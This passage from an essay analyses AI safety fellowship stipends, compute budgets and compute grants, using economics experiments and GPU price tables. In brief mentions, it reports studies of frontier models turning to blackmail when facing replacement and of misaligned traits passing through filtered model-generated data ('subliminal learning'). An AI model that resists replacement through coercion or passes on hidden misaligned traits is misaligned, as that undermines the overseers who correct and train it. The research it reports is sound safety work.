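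Deserranno argues that the women used pay as a clue to what the job was, since neither BRAC nor the position had existed in their villages before. In a separate experiment with 6,844 people, those who saw the highest figure were 17% more likely to think that health promoters did the work for money rather than to improve health, and they expected the job to involve more selling. The average figure had no such effect and didn't significantly discourage former volunteers. When recruiting, BRAC now plays down the earnings and emphasizes volunteering, according to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*.

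The Zambian experiment varied career prospects instead of pay, but it's the only one of the three that measured effects on the people the workers served. For *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) worked with the government as it created a new rural health worker position. Recruitment posters advertised a route to becoming a nurse or clinical officer in half of 48 districts and emphasized serving the community in the other half. Everyone hired then trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects, so later differences in performance should reflect who had applied.

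The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results and more ambition. These applicants seemed a little less devoted to their communities on average, though the difference could have been chance. There was no such difference among the strongest candidates, and the hiring panels mostly chose strong candidates. Those hired through the career posters made 29% more household visits. In the areas they served, the share of underweight children was 5 percentage points lower than the 21% elsewhere.

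### How far the experiments carry over

The studies disagree partly because of what applicants already knew. A Mexican government salary doesn't make the work seem selfish, whereas high earnings from selling soap make a job look like sales. Ability also mattered. BRAC recruited from small groups of women with similar schooling, so there were few exceptionally able people for higher pay to attract, and its officers chose from two or three applicants after short interviews. Zambia's panels could interview nearly five candidates per position and compare their exam results.

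MATS looks more like Zambia in this respect, since it had about 18 applicants for each offer in Summer 2026 and tested technical skill in detail. But the condition Ashraf and colleagues consider most important is that able people have better options elsewhere, so that those who apply do so because they care about the work.

Suppose one engineer could earn $5,000 a week elsewhere and a weaker one could earn $2,500. At a stipend of $2,000 a week, the stronger engineer comes only if the mission is worth at least $3,000 a week to them, while the weaker one needs to value it at only $500. At $3,000, the weaker engineer will come without caring about the mission at all. The stronger one must still value it at $2,000, so a program that picks the most skilled applicants also gets committed ones. At $5,000, the stronger engineer no longer gives anything up, so picking for skill no longer ensures commitment.

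MATS's stipend is low enough for this to work with experienced engineers, though not with students who have no well-paid alternative. Anthropic's $4,615 a week is close to the point where this stops working for many engineers. The chance of a job afterwards weakens the effect further at both programs, because someone who expects to join a lab weighs their current salary against that job as well as a few months of stipend. The Zambian result is therefore a better argument for a moderate raise at MATS than for Anthropic's current rate.

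The Ugandan result is most relevant to people who know little about AI safety. A reader who first learns of a fellowship from a headline about $3,850 a week may take it for a well-paid route into a technology company, so someone who wants to prevent disasters may ignore it. People already in the field have better information. Low pay can also give a bad impression. One MATS alumnus said the stipend had shown that the program was serious and wanted more than "fresh grads with nothing else to do".

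For fellowships, the most useful finding from Mexico may be that the higher wage mattered most for acceptance when jobs were far away or in difficult places. A fellowship in Berkeley requires many people to leave home for months, though MATS already covers travel and housing, which should remove part of that obstacle. The effect is unlikely to be the same size for fellowships, since the Mexican recruits were taking regular jobs at wages close to what they had earned before, and people accepting a 12-week MATS fellowship also have to consider what they will do afterward.

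## What compute budgets make possible

Compute budgets mainly affect which experiments fellows can run, though they may also attract some applicants. Some of the money pays for calls to commercial models, which companies charge for by the amount of text. Some pays to rent graphics processors, which fellows use to run open-weight models (models anyone can download) or fine-tune them (train them further on new data). Fellows also use the budget to have models write training examples and grade answers, because reading 50,000 responses themselves would take too long.

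*MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, by a fellow in the January to March 2026 cohort, describes a typical setup. The fellow rented processors from Runpod but later preferred Modal, which costs about 1.5 times as much and can start an experiment on about 50 processors from one script. OpenRouter gave access to many companies' models for a 5% fee. MATS also paid for a $200-a-month subscription to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which the fellow used for all coding.

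### What $4,000 and $16,000 buy

MATS offered about $4,000 a month for compute in Summer 2026 and offers up to $16,000 for Winter 2027. Fellows could use this money to rent H100s, Nvidia processors common in AI research. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Runpod's *Rent NVIDIA H100 GPUs from $2.89/hr* also lists a cheaper tier at $1.99.

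The table assumes $3 an hour and a four-week month. The times for training a model from scratch come from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which measured how fast small groups of processors could reproduce well-known models. The other rows use round guesses: three hours on one H100 for a fine-tuning run, three cents to get and grade a short answer, and $5 for each attempt by an AI agent at a long task.

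| Use | Cost of one | $4,000 a month | $16,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 running day and night | $2,000 | 2 | 8 |
| Fine-tuning run | $9 | 440 | 1,780 |
| Training a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch | $2,300 | 1 | 6 |
| Training a 2.8-billion-parameter model from scratch | $8,600 | none | 1 |
| Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch | $18,400 | none | none |
| Test with 50,000 short answers | $1,500 | 2 | 10 |
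| Attempt by an agent at a long task | $5 | 800 | 3,200 |

Choosing older processors doesn't save much. Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, lists an A100 at $1.35 an hour, about half the price of an H100, but the A100 takes a little over twice as long to train the 1-billion-parameter model. Newer processors use up a budget quickly. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports a late-November price of $9.52 an hour for a B200. At that price, $16,000 would keep only two or three running.

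Theoretical work needs almost no compute budget, beyond perhaps a subscription to an AI assistant. Evaluations mostly need calls to commercial models. For example, Anthropic fellows put 16 frontier models in simulated companies to see whether they would turn to blackmail or other harmful behavior when facing replacement. A small study of this kind would fit within $4,000, but one with long tasks and many repeats could use up $16,000.

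Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, usually requires open-weight models, because companies don't let customers look inside commercial ones. Small models need only one or two H100 GPUs, so $4,000 pays for a lot of computing time, but the largest open-weight models need eight or more just to load.

Training experiments can cost far more. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from its scores, and every attempt adds to the compute bill. The MATS fellow reports that a few people doing this work spent over $40,000 in three months. The standard budget of $1,000 a week, or $12,000 for the program, would have covered less than a third of that. The Winter 2027 maximum of $48,000 could cover such a project.

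The fellow also says MATS planned to double the budget to $2,000 a week for the next cohort to encourage more ambitious projects. MATS had advertised $1,000 a week for that cohort, Summer 2026, so it may have raised the amount after applications opened.

### Academic hardware and short fellowships

Many academics have less computing power than they want. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 and found that a typical respondent could use four processors for days at a time. Most (85%) had no budget for renting more, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their hardware at 3 out of 5 or lower. One reported waiting up to two or three days to use the hardware, and another said waits were much longer around deadlines. The survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so people unhappy with their hardware may have been more likely to answer.

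*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still cites that survey as evidence of the shortage. American researchers can also apply for time on national systems, but those at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of it between 2014 and 2023. The current award for ACCESS, which allocates the time, ends in 2027, and a permanent national resource for AI is still being planned.

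*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,921 papers from three leading language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among the 2025 papers with enough detail, the median hardware was equivalent to about four A100s. Two H100s are roughly as powerful, so $4,000 a month gives a fellow about as much computing power as the typical paper used, and $16,000 a month gives four times as much.

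Even the smaller budget has an advantage over a university cluster, because a fellow who rents processors doesn't have to queue. If every experiment had to wait three days, a fellow would get at most 28 rounds of results in 12 weeks. Universities still have a good reason to own their hardware, because in 2024 a machine with eight A100s cost under $200,000 to buy, compared with about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. That saving depends on using the machine for years, and a fellow needs it for only 12 weeks.

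Renting also lets people finish sooner for the same money. The MATS fellow at first ran experiments overnight, then realized that two processors for eight hours cost the same as 32 for half an hour, about $48 at $3 per processor-hour. The fellow made much faster progress after switching to the shorter runs. This is a stronger reason to give fellows rented processors than to give them a very large budget, although someone who gets results several times a day will probably want to run more experiments.

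### Waste and the choice of topic

More compute doesn't help if a fellow can't keep up with the results. The MATS fellow tried running four substantial experiments at once with AI assistants, and all four had critical logical flaws because the fellow couldn't supervise them all. Two at a time was manageable. AI assistants have made experiments easy to start, so checking them is more likely to slow a fellow down. The fellow and a teammate also requested $3,000 on top of their budget, but the fellow later thought they could have been "a lot more stringent" about spending.

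This is one person's account, and programs rarely publish what fellows spend, so it's hard to say how much of the money fellows waste or leave unused. A theorist who spends nothing costs the program little if $16,000 is a limit that fellows draw on when they need it. But if the program sets aside the full amount for everyone, every $19,200 left over could have paid another MATS fellow's stipend.

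A large budget can also influence what people study. When compute has a separate budget, fellows have little reason to choose a question that needs less of it. Chen and colleagues found that papers on AI agents, code and language modeling used the most hardware, while papers on syntax or sentiment used less. But that may only show that some subjects need more hardware, not that money draws researchers toward them. Allen and Taufer worry that professors choose fundable topics because universities treat grants as a sign of success, though they say the field still needs to find out how often this happens. Fellows face less of this pressure because they aren't promoted for using more compute. A small budget also affects the choice of topic, since it rules out most reinforcement learning.

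### Does more compute lead to better research?

Chen and colleagues found only a weak link between computing power and citations. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most computing power had 84 to 90% of all the computing power but received only 27 to 32% of citations. After adjusting for factors such as year and topic, they found that a paper with ten times the computing power ranked about 3.5 percentile points higher in citations. By that estimate, the fourfold difference between compute budgets of $4,000 and $16,000 would correspond to about two percentile points.

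However, the study measured the largest group of processors that each paper reported, not how long they ran, and only 39% of papers gave both the type and number of processors. Citations are also a poor measure of whether research makes AI safer. The result still makes me doubt that quadrupling everyone's budget would help the average project much, although it could allow a few projects that would otherwise be impossible.

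The fellowships' own figures aren't enough to tell whether larger compute budgets help fellows produce more research. Anthropic said in its posting for the May and July 2026 cohorts that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers, and in its call for the January 2027 cohort that over 65% had published work. The compute budget had risen by half since the first cohort. The lower second figure doesn't necessarily mean that output per fellow fell as compute grew, because recent fellows may still be writing up their results, and a fellow can produce a paper without having published it yet.

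MATS has a similar figure from when it advertised smaller budgets. According to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, 75% of fellows in that extension published something, including forum posts and code. They had four months on top of the main program, so they should have produced more than most fellows. The first cohort with an advertised budget of $8,000 a month finished on December 4, 2026, and most of its papers will take months to appear.

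One of the best-known Anthropic projects probably didn't need much compute. Fellows Alex Cloud and Minh Le, with several coauthors, studied what they called subliminal learning. They had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student developed the same preference. Misaligned behavior also passed from teacher to student, even after the researchers rigorously filtered the data. The effect appeared only when both models came from the same base model.

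To show this, the researchers had to generate and filter data, fine-tune student models, question them, and repeat the process with other traits and pairs of models. They didn't need to train a large model from scratch, and a good idea and careful comparisons mattered more than a large cluster. If each student cost $9 to fine-tune and $20 for data and testing, then ten traits, four pairs of models and three repeats would require 120 students and cost about $3,500. Failed attempts and early tests could easily have made the real cost several times higher.

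The project also had experienced mentors, including Samuel Marks and Owain Evans, so it is hard to know how much the compute budget contributed. Good mentors attract strong applicants, suggest better questions and may be better at getting extra money. At MATS in Winter 2023–24, mentors chose their own fellows and accepted between 2.6% and 33% of applicants, and 38% of fellows said mentorship was the most valuable part of the program. Contacts also help. The 2026 fellow avoided pursuing two ideas after learning in casual conversation that other people were already working on them.

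A simple comparison of fellows with large and small budgets would mix all these effects together. MATS could learn more by comparing fellows whose requests for extra compute it narrowly approved with fellows whose requests it narrowly refused.

### Grants for compute alone

Grants that cover only experiments suit people who already have an income. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports AI safety research, gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 to rent A100 GPUs for a first technical safety project. Clymer tested whether models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks would also follow them on hard ones. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the models often didn't. The project led to a paper and a public benchmark. The fund chose this grant as a highlight and warns that its highlights are probably not typical.

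*We've given out USD50,000 in rapid grants*, from the AI safety course provider BlueDot Impact, describes 77 grants totaling just over $50,000. Most were for compute, and they were typically a few hundred dollars each. In Winter 2027, one technical MATS fellow could spend almost as much as all 77 grants combined. A few hundred dollars can pay for a small evaluation or a replication, but not for a $40,000 reinforcement learning project. BlueDot has since raised its limit to $20,000 and widened the program to include living costs and events. Its *Rapid Grants* puts the total at $4.3 million across 1,362 grants.

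Doctoral students on the Cooperative AI Foundation's fellowship without a stipend have $7,000 a year to split between conferences and compute. A student who spends $2,500 on a conference has $4,500 left, enough to run two H100s for about a month. A technical MATS fellow with the maximum budget could spend that much in eight days, but the student has a whole year to use it and may also have access to a university cluster.

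The AI company Thinking Machines Lab offers much more, but with conditions. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) promised up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service. It had recently released open-weight models called Inkling and wanted research on the safety of such models, including work on safeguards that survive further training. Researchers can't use the credits to test other companies' commercial models or rent processors elsewhere, and unused credits expire after 12 months.

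Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) also requires written approval before researchers publish work that uses the company's materials or mentions the company. That probably covers most experiments run on Tinker. For example, a researcher who found that users could easily remove Inkling's safeguards would need the company's permission to publish. The company also gets a permanent license to use the research, including to train its own models.

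Fellows have more choice when their program pays for compute from several providers. For example, the Cooperative AI Foundation's $7,000 would be more useful than $50,000 in Tinker credits for a study comparing several companies' commercial models.
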